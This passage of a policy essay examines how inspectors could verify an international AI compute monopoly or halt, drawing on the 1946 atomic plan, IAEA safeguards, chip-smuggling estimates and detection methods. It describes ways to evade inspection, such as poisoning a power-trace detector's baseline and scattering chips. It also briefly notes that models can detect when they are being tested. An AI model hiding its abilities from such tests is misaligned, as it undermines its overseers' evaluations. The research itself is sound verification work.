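The United States would give up its bombs only after international control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone before it opened its territory. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist who advised his country's delegation, describes the deadlock in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986). The Authority would have begun with an inventory of the world's uranium, which meant admitting foreigners to the Soviet Union long before the Americans had to disarm. But the Soviet government relied on the secrecy of its military and industrial sites as protection against an atomic attack, so it would not accept even the reduced inspection in the American plan. During the UN talks, a Soviet expert refused even to discuss aerial and ground surveys, saying they touched on economic matters unrelated to atomic energy.

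The Commission adopted its first report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Six days earlier, Goldschmidt writes, the first Soviet reactor had started up without the knowledge of the Commission's diplomats and scientists. A few weeks later Britain secretly decided to make its own bomb. These programmes show that governments could conceal major steps when inspectors had no right to look for them, and that the temptation to cheat was already real. Because inspectors had no such right, the programmes did not test the American plan.

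In June 1947 Gromyko proposed something closer to a system of control. Countries would keep their own mines, reactors and plants, and an International Control Commission would inspect them periodically, check the accounts and investigate suspected violations. The commission would have its own laboratories so that its staff could keep up with the technology. The ban on weapons would still have to take effect first. In April 1948 the majority rejected the proposal by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt helped draft their reasons, one of which was that the scheme provided no effective means of detecting secret activities.

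Twenty years later most of the same governments supported a similar arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also leaves atomic industry in national hands, protects the right to peaceful research and relies on international inspectors to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them. Unlike the Soviet scheme, it lets five countries keep their weapons for the time being. The inspections proposed in 1947 would also have covered uranium mines, which the treaty's inspections originally left out. Goldschmidt came to think that he and his colleagues had missed a good agreement by holding out for a better one, although he doubted that negotiators could have finished a treaty before the first Soviet test in 1949.

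### What inspection without ownership achieved and missed

No one has set up the Authority, though some countries later shared ownership of particular enrichment plants. Instead, countries adopted national ownership with international inspection, which the consultants had thought hopeless. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to declare all its nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Scheinman (2005), in *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, likens the work to bank auditing.

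Inspection worked better at declared sites than the consultants had predicted. From 1970 until a dispute with North Korea in 1993, the agency detected no diversion of material under its supervision. Some diversion may have gone undetected, but Scheinman takes the record to mean that countries were using the declared material peacefully. In North Korea, the inspectors found signs that the government had not reported all its material. This record is a serious objection to the consultants' first reason for ownership, because the inspectors were judging lawful national programmes from inside, which ownership was supposed to make unnecessary.

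The failure came at undeclared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people and cost about a billion dollars. The agency had assumed that a secret programme would eventually cause discrepancies in the accounts of declared material, or that foreign intelligence services would notice it. But Iraq had built a separate chain of facilities, so an accurate audit of the declared ones did not reveal the programme. Routine inspections took place only at points that Iraq and the agency had agreed on beforehand.

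Iraq also weakens the consultants' belief that nobody could hide a whole weapons programme. The five-step calculation assumed that inspectors had some chance of noticing each step. When they have no right to go near any of them, five steps may be no easier to find than one. The consultants could fairly reply that their Authority would have had surveyors in the country and a way to demand access to suspicious places. But those are inspection powers, which an agency that owns nothing could also have.

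Governments then gave the IAEA some of these powers. In the early 1990s its board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared places and could act on information from national intelligence services. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. Countries that sign it must report on their uranium mines, their nuclear research, the buildings at nuclear sites and their exports of certain equipment. Inspectors gain access to more places, in some cases at two hours' notice or less, and can take environmental samples to look for traces of secret work. Much of this resembles what the UN Commission had recommended in 1946 for an agency that would also run the dangerous plants.

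The stronger system still cannot guarantee success. Scheinman notes that the agency cannot send inspectors to search the countryside, and that even if it could, it would never be certain that a government had declared everything. More money, information and legal authority would improve its chances.

International ownership would have changed less in Iraq than the red-light image suggests. Treaty members must declare all their nuclear material, so secret enrichment was already a violation, and nobody had to prove what Iraq intended to do with the product. A duty to declare can make undeclared possession a breach without an international owner. Whether AI chips could serve as the same kind of signal is a separate question. In the terms of the earlier formula, r was already high for the Iraqi plants and f was far too low. An Atomic Development Authority would have run all the lawful enrichment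 plants itself, so its inspectors would not have had to audit national ones, but they would still have had to find the secret ones. The consultants meant ownership to make that search simpler and never proposed it as a replacement for searching.

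## Which inspection tasks remain and which shrink

The consultants of 1946 hoped that ownership would settle most questions about known plants and leave inspectors to search for secret ones. Researchers on AI agreements now divide the work more finely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that owners of large clusters of AI chips must declare both the clusters and their uses. Inspectors then have to confirm four things:

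1. Owners have described their uses truthfully.
2. Those uses obey the rules.
3. Declared sites have no large uses that the owners left out.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared site.

A large use, in this scheme, occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, whether the chips stand in one building or in many.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks and will choose the weakest. The overall chance of detection is therefore roughly the lowest of the four separate chances:

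p ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄).

Suppose that inspectors would notice a false report, a breach of the rules or an unreported use 90 per cent of the time, but an undeclared site only 40 per cent of the time. A government that knows this and wants to cheat will build an undeclared site, so the chance of detection is about 40 per cent. That chance stays the same if a treaty abolishes the other three tasks. A sole developer could therefore greatly reduce the amount of inspection needed, but cheating would be no riskier unless the freed inspectors joined the search for undeclared sites. This approximation ignores cost, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, and a secret data centre may cost a government much more than a false report.

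### Checking the uses that owners declare

To test a declared training run, inspectors can repeat parts of it. The developer saves the model weights at regular intervals, keeps the code and data for the steps in between, and gives the inspectors a hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the developer cannot quietly rewrite the records later. The inspectors choose intervals at random, load the saved weights, run the same data through the same code, and see whether they arrive at the next set of saved weights. If a fraction q of the intervals is false and they repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

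1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 1 per cent of the intervals false, 300 checks would catch the developer about 95 per cent of the time.

This assumes that a false interval always fails the test. A developer might be able to forge records of a run that never took place and still pass, and researchers need better ways to detect such forgeries. The inspectors also need a computer that both sides trust, because the developer will not load its weights onto a machine that might leak them, and the inspectors will not trust a result from a machine that the developer could have altered.

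Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to avoid relying on chips that both sides trust. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, would produce hashes of the traffic while the developer kept the readable version. Inspectors could later demand a random sample, which the developer would bring to an isolated room. Each side would repeat the computation there on its own hardware, and the two would compare results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar method to all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre.

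Once inspectors know that a report is truthful, they still have to decide whether the use it describes is lawful. If the rule is a compute threshold, they add up the FLOP. If the rule concerns what a model can do, they have to test the model and confirm that it is the same one the developer trained or is using. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the tests in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic. But existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack by a government, and the science of testing AI systems is at an early stage.

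### Accounting for what the chips did

A developer could report one training run truthfully and conduct another beside it. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* counts this kind of asymmetry among the main challenges for inspectors: negative claims carry a heavier burden of proof than positive ones. Records of one run can show that it took place, but to show that no other run did, the owner must account for nearly everything the chips were doing. Inspectors therefore calculate

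unexplained computation = total computation at the site − verified uses.

Inspectors can estimate the total computing work from power use, temperature and network traffic. Hidden work may make declared jobs run unusually slowly, or make chips draw more power than the declared jobs require.

The lower the threshold, the more accurate the sum has to be. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP a month. If inspectors can account for this only to within 10 per cent, the margin of error is 10^24 FLOP a month, enough for one complete run at the limit in the MAGIC and MIRI proposals. At MacAskill's threshold of 10^27 FLOP, the same margin would take about 80 years to add up to one forbidden run. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors, but an agreement with a limit of 10^24 FLOP cannot.

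Inspectors can also learn about violations from people. Baker and colleagues count six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three need no new technology and can help with all four tasks. Many people would know something, since the published credits name 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But a government could choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little, and fewer people will know anything as AI takes over more of the engineering. Violators could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

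### Finding undeclared sites by counting chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They would also track new chips from the factory. To find how many chips were missing, they would subtract those found at declared sites or verifiably destroyed from the number manufactured. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and expect the chips already in circulation to cause the most trouble.

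A chip could also help prove its location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret digital key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If someone extracted the key, though, another device could reply instead. Inspectors can already use counting and cameras if governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart thought that secure location checks would require better protection against tampering.

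Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to find only the chips that were already unaccounted for when the agreement began. Control of new chips has to continue, but their production is concentrated. Only three firms make the special memory that advanced AI chips use, and TSMC dominates the final step of packaging memory and processor together.

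### If the body holds every large cluster

Suppose a treaty bans everyone except the sole developer from owning a large cluster, whatever its purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can verify such a limit on ownership just by searching for undeclared sites. They do not need to read other people's training records or measure their power use, because nobody else is allowed to hold enough chips to matter. The developer's members would still want to know what it was doing with its own chips, but that concerns only one organisation.

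Under this rule the "red light" of 1946 works for AI, because any hall with thousands of AI chips that does not belong to the body is a breach, and inspectors can recognise it without finding out what the chips are doing. The rule should also make chip accounting easier. The factories would have only one lawful customer for large orders, so a large delivery to anybody else would stand out, whereas a verifier-only body would have to pick it out from many legal sales. Exclusive ownership therefore helps inspectors find breaches as well as recognise them, at least when the chips are new. It helps much less with finding chips that someone bought before the treaty and never declared.

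Defining a large cluster creates a problem that uranium mines did not. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together. If each data centre is legal, possession is not evidence of a violation, and inspectors must check whether the owners are working together. A lower limit on ownership reduces this risk. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a cheat would have to combine hundreds of small clusters to match one 5,000-chip site. But inspectors would then have to deal with many more owners, including universities.

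The rule would also be extremely disruptive. Hospitals, banks and software companies that use AI on a large scale would have to run it on the body's computers, and today's data centre owners would have to hand over their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Neither MAGIC nor "Intelsat for AGI" goes this far. MAGIC would let cloud companies keep operating, and Forethought lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership.

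### If others keep large clusters to run AI

Possessing a large cluster is no longer evidence of a violation once outsiders may keep one for lawful purposes. The chips that run an existing model can also train a new one, so an inspector who finds 10,000 of them in a declared data centre can't tell from their presence alone whether the operator is complying. The chance of recognising a forbidden operation on sight, called r in the discussion of the 1946 plan, is therefore low again. Inspectors must determine how the chips are being used, just as they would have had to distinguish lawful from forbidden uses of a nationally owned uranium plant.

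Exclusivity still simplifies the question. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors verifying limits on development alone need not check every other use in detail. They can establish how much computing went into training and examine only that part. If outsiders could train nothing, inspectors would only need to show that this amount was zero. But MAGIC lets others train narrow systems below a compute threshold. Inspectors would have to add up the permitted runs and check that a series of small ones was not one large run carried out in stages. They might also have to decide whether a medical system was still narrow.

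A verifier-only body under the MIRI draft has almost the same job, since that draft would also let people keep using existing AI. Having a lawful developer elsewhere does not help an inspector in a commercial data centre tell what the chips there are doing.

One way to make the question easier is to alter the connections between the chips. During training, large numbers of chips must exchange corrections to the weights, whereas a chip that answers questions sends out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes one byte. If a group can send ten million bytes a second, one full exchange takes

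10^12 / 10^7 = 10^5 seconds,

or about 28 hours, while a page of text takes a few thousandths of a second at most. Owners could make this change with slightly modified existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

The method has limits. Developers can exchange corrections less often or compress them, and services that produce video need faster connections. At a low threshold, a cheat may not need to connect the groups at all, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

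### How well inspectors can tell training from other work

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development. There has been progress since then, but on a small scale. In one of the most recent experiments, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 23.4 hours of recordings. A program learned how the current behaves when the chip is idle or running an AI model, without seeing any examples of training, and then flagged whatever looked different.

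The experiment included 188 bursts of training, the shortest lasting five seconds, hidden among ordinary work. The program detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It also flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples of training under five kinds of disguise, such as irregular timing and a lower power limit.

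This improves on two other experiments from 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, that used labelled examples of training. According to Kimpson, their programs were 97 and 98 per cent accurate in normal conditions but detected fewer than half of the cases under some unfamiliar disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the loss with an additional test.

Kimpson's method depends on an honest recording of permitted work, which inspectors must make on the operator's own chips. An operator could secretly train a model during the recording, so that the program accepts training as normal. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recording that sets the alarm level, detection of one disguised run fell from 100 per cent to zero. The program gave no warning of the fault, and testing it on a known example of training did not reveal the fault either,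 because it still recognised undisguised training.

The experiment on one chip is weak evidence about a data centre. Its AI model had 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier system, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to defeat the detector. A single false alarm is too little to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips had a probe and raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Because a large run involves many chips, inspectors could ignore alarms that did not occur on many chips at once, but a cheat might then stagger the work. The evidence for whole data centres is weaker still, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its methods on simulated data for lack of real measurements.

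Work on repeating computations is at a similar stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system with network taps on one rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Physical inspection is further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the most straightforward verification method and rates it as deployable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor the chips continuously. The paper also cites a judgement that the highest levels of assurance, which are meant to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

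Under the MIRI draft, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, owners must switch off chips that nobody can verify, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. As a last resort, the authorities can cut the power to a whole facility. An agreement could therefore begin before workload verification was ready, but it would harm lawful users. If inspectors could not distinguish training from other work, large data centres would have to close even if they only ran existing chatbots. The exceptions would be clusters below the size limit and sites that had slowed their connections enough or had given inspectors direct access to their code.

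Unlike a body that only verifies, a sole developer could take over the idle chips and run the chatbots itself. That would restore the service and change this version of the monopoly into the one where the developer holds every large cluster. The better inspectors become at telling uses of the chips apart, the less reason there is for such a takeover.

### If members may train with permission

The draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" would license members to train above 10^27 FLOP, as long as their models did not learn to automate AI research. Inspectors would then have all four tasks outside the body: confirming that the member is running the approved code and data, that the model's abilities stay within the limit, that the same chips are not also training something else, and that the member has no secret site. A verifier-only body that licensed several companies would have the same four tasks.

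The limit on abilities is especially hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the example of a rule that limits computer code to 5 per cent of the training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But nobody can currently establish the full extent of a model's abilities, and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. An inspector may find that a model can automate research, but can't rule it out from a poor score. The project's experience of building advanced AI might help it design better tests, as the consultants of 1946 expected of their Authority.

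MacAskill's high threshold makes unreported runs easier to notice. But it also allows very large runs without permission, so inspection work shrinks partly because more training is left unregulated. Non-members in good standing would have to stay below the same threshold "verifiably", so inspectors would need access to their data centres too.

The table below compares the three versions of the monopoly with a verifier-only body that enforces a halt, as in the MIRI draft. It covers inspection of everyone except the sole developer.

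| Task | Verifier-only body enforcing a halt | Sole developer holds every large cluster | Others run AI and narrow systems on large clusters | Members may train with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that declared uses are true | Remains, mainly to separate training from other uses | Disappears | Remains, mainly to separate training from other uses | Remains in full |
| Confirm that uses obey the rules | Size limits and the content of medium-sized runs | Disappears | Size limits and whether systems are narrow | Size limits and what each licensed model can do |
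| Find unreported uses at declared sites | Remains in full | Shrinks to checking that small clusters do not combine | Remains in full | Remains, with more room for error at 10^27 FLOP |
| Find undeclared sites | Remains in full | Remains, but new chips have one lawful large buyer | Remains in full | Remains in full |

### Forbidden research

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training because a ban on training weakens if outsiders keep finding ways to train with less compute. Scher and his co-authors assume a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, five years of progress would reduce a run of 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21. A cluster of 16 H100s, which today would need about five years for the original run, could then produce an equally capable model in just over a week.

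Each country would have a domestic agency explain the restrictions to researchers and punish those who broke them. International inspectors could interview people who had worked on the forbidden subjects, track where they were employed, and place auditors in organisations that do closely related work. Scher lists 28 measures for checking compliance with such restrictions. In a known AI company, for example, software could scan all the code and report only signs of forbidden research, and staff could register their plans in advance. Companies such as OpenAI could keep offering their existing models.

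Inspectors would also examine the training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better method on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit it, and most of those would be monitored. This measure cannot detect a team that also has a large secret cluster. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most promising measures against secret teams. A reward scheme for whistleblowers could resemble that of the American securities regulator, which offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International search warrants are another possibility. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none has ever done so.

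Research is harder to detect than training because it can use so few chips. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days. A cluster of that size would be legal and unmonitored under the MIRI draft, so possessing one would not reveal the research. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious programme would eventually need more chips.

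A secret project would also need people, at least for now. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers and guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If AI systems can do the research themselves, inspectors will learn much less from interviews and employment records, and a cheat will need only the chips and a capable model. Inspectors would then have to screen what people ask AI systems to do. A sole developer that held every large cluster could do most of this screening on its own machines, but it would have to read a large share of the world's requests to AI. If others kept large clusters, they would have to screen the requests themselves and prove to inspectors that they had screened them all.

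How tightly a sole developer needs to restrict other people's research depends partly on how long its monopoly has to last. The MIRI draft's halt may continue for decades, and it cannot hold if the compute needed for training keeps falling for many years. A monopoly meant to last two or three years might hold without such tight restrictions, especially if the developer lowered the compute threshold as methods improved, as MAGIC would. The developer's own researchers would know better than any outside inspector how quickly methods were improving. But each reduction in the threshold would bring smaller clusters under the ban, so the developer would inspect researchers less but have to inspect more sites.

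The body's continuing research would also create problems that a general halt avoids. Every improvement that leaked would make a hidden project cheaper, and Scher observes that such secrets are often small and hard to protect. Evidence of forbidden research would also become more ambiguous. Under a halt, an unexplained improvement in anyone's AI is a reason to investigate, but if a sole developer keeps releasing better systems, other people's products will improve for lawful reasons.

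Some research would endanger even a short monopoly. Slow connections between chips and limits on ownership work only while it is difficult to train a frontier model on many small, separate clusters. A sole developer that relied on either measure would have to stop others from researching how to make such training easier, even if it allowed them to do other research.

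## How much computing power could stay hidden

A forbidden research programme, like any other hidden project, eventually needs chips, and inspectors must look for undeclared chips under every version of the monopoly. Their ability to find them has not been tested under any treaty. The closest evidence comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have tried to count the chips smuggled in despite the rules.

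### Two ways of counting smuggled chips

The fullest count, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers chips that smugglers physically moved into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, made one estimate by following chips as they left the legal trade, which it calls diversion, and another by studying the market in China where smugglers sell them. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

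Epoch AI used indictments and press reports to list twelve cases of chip diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 may have gone to China. Treaty inspectors would compare imports with on-site counts in the same way for every large buyer.

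Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have arrived, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The size of the increase depends on the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has come to light. Epoch AI's median estimate of this rate is about 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent).

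In simplified form, the estimate is

total smuggled = known chips that really arrived / detection rate.

If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 25 per cent implies a total of 520,000. The total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each uncertain number at random, and got a median of about 530,000 with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

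The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips. It allowed for bigger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States also restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed to comply with earlier rules. One firm reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware in those months. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

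Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because prosecutors had put specific quantities on record. The combined figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. Averaging makes the interval narrower than either original interval, which is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. The estimates are not fully independent, since several cases appear in both.

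Earlier estimates were lower than Epoch AI's but overlapped with it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, which weakens the support their overlap provides. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it thinks smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer, faster chips.

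### Customs records and model weights

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a later study from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traces three supply routes. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They used companies without the proper credentials and included the chips in much larger contracts. In the second, exporters sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The third runs through companies whose real owners are hard to identify, and Megaspeed is again the example.

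At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, those 50 shipments would have held fewer than 450 chips. The individual sales Kondi documented therefore total roughly 500 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. She counts only chips that documents mention explicitly and says her figures almost certainly understate the true volume, so this kind of tracing is much better evidence of how smugglers work than of how many chips they move.

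Trade statistics cover far more goods but give less detail about each. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole difference consisted of AI chips at $30,000 to $70,000 each, it would represent 45,000 to 110,000 chips. Some of these could be the same chips as in the Megaspeed case, so adding the figures together could count them twice.

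Customs records also disagree for innocent reasons. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain that China lists the country where goods were made, whereas Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Because the Indonesian and Malaysian machines cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, they infer that many of the machines contain AI chips. All three write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. By its count, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for more than a million H100s, and newer chips would do more computation with the same power. Nanos and his co-authors believe the largest source is re-export from the United States.

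The most unusual evidence comes from the AI models themselves. Training starts from random weights, and traces of those starting values survive in the finished model. The pattern of random numbers depends on how many processor cores the chip has, so the traces can help identify the chip that generated them. For *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), Will DePue searched for combinations of hardware and settings that would reproduce the traces in models whose weights anyone can download.

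Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, a recent, restricted generation of Nvidia chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched the previous generation, Hopper. DePue checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. The six matches were also very unlikely to be due to chance. Among some six trillion combinations, the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, but the strongest matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it.

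According to DePue, the traces identify the chips that created the starting weights, which makes it likely, but does not prove, that the same chips did the training. Specially configured AMD chips could in principle leave the same pattern, but he ruled them out for one model and thinks them very unlikely for the other five. The traces also don't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the law. A company might have rented them abroad, for example. The finding therefore confirms that the restricted chips were in use, but it can't be used to calculate how many were smuggled.

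Inspectors could not use this method on a hidden project, because the project would not publish its weights. DePue's estimates of size may be more useful to them. He calculates that each model needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. Based on Epoch AI's figures, one such chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so these clusters were equivalent to roughly 1,250 to 7,500 H100s. Buildings that house clusters of this size are hard to recognise from outside.

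### What a data centre looks like from outside

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs a large power supply and extensive cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart put the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The table combines this with figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected for smaller sites, rounding the power down to one kilowatt per chip.

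| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary sites that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | The biggest cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Several hundred known data centres or more, factories, paper mills |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
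| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of business premises |

Satellites can identify larger data centres because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. Ten thousand H100s fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, and only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. The four it missed were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis is weak support for a limit of 10,000 chips, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

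Other signs of a data centre can be ambiguous or hidden. Infrared images can reveal a building that stays at almost the same temperature day and night, as a busy data centre does. But satellite images are unlikely to distinguish a data centre full of AI chips from one that stores email. Electricity companies can look for customers with a large, steady demand, but cryptocurrency mines have one too, and American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States. A government could also generate power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that some aircraft carriers already have reactors with an output in the low hundreds of megawatts. Geophysical sensors can detect underground construction but not its purpose.

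Construction also leaves records, such as permit applications, payments, and sales of transformers and chillers. Epoch AI used public documents and satellite images to catalogue large data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. That figure does not measure what inspectors could find, because Epoch AI did not set out to find smaller data centres. But most owners of the catalogued sites were not hiding them, which probably made them easier to find.

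A project can weaken all the physical signs by scattering its chips. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips each would hold as many as one 130-megawatt site, and each would look like a hospital or a supermarket. The disadvantage is that every site needs a lease, staff and deliveries. If each had a 2 per cent chance of being noticed, independently of the others, the chance that inspectors would notice at least one would be

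1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

If each site had a 0.5 per cent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be only 39 per cent. Scattering therefore protects a project only if each site is very hard to notice, and one informer who knew the addresses could expose them all.

Like scattering, better hardware would make computing power harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After five years at that rate, chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would draw about 12 megawatts instead of 130, close to the limit of what Clymer's classifier could recognise. This would help only a project that kept getting new chips, because a stockpile hidden before the treaty would use as much power as before.

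Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They return to production figures to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to particular owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China in general, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of these and leave about a million untraced.

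Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them, but they think a search may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. A lost chip is hard to find because it can't be distinguished from other computer hardware at a distance, whereas uranium leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can sample.

### An estimate for a treaty

Smuggling figures describe a world without a treaty, but the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* tries to estimate how much computing power could stay hidden under one. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They must then locate all existing chips, each assuming that the other is trying to cheat.

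*Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments locate chips. Most chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power stations produce. The governments trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Together these steps produce the 98.5 per cent figure mentioned earlier, and the located chips then move to licensed sites. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox say that around 99 per cent of chips are in large data centres that owners could readily declare. If that is right, sales records are needed mainly to trace the last 1 per cent and to check that nobody has left out a large site.

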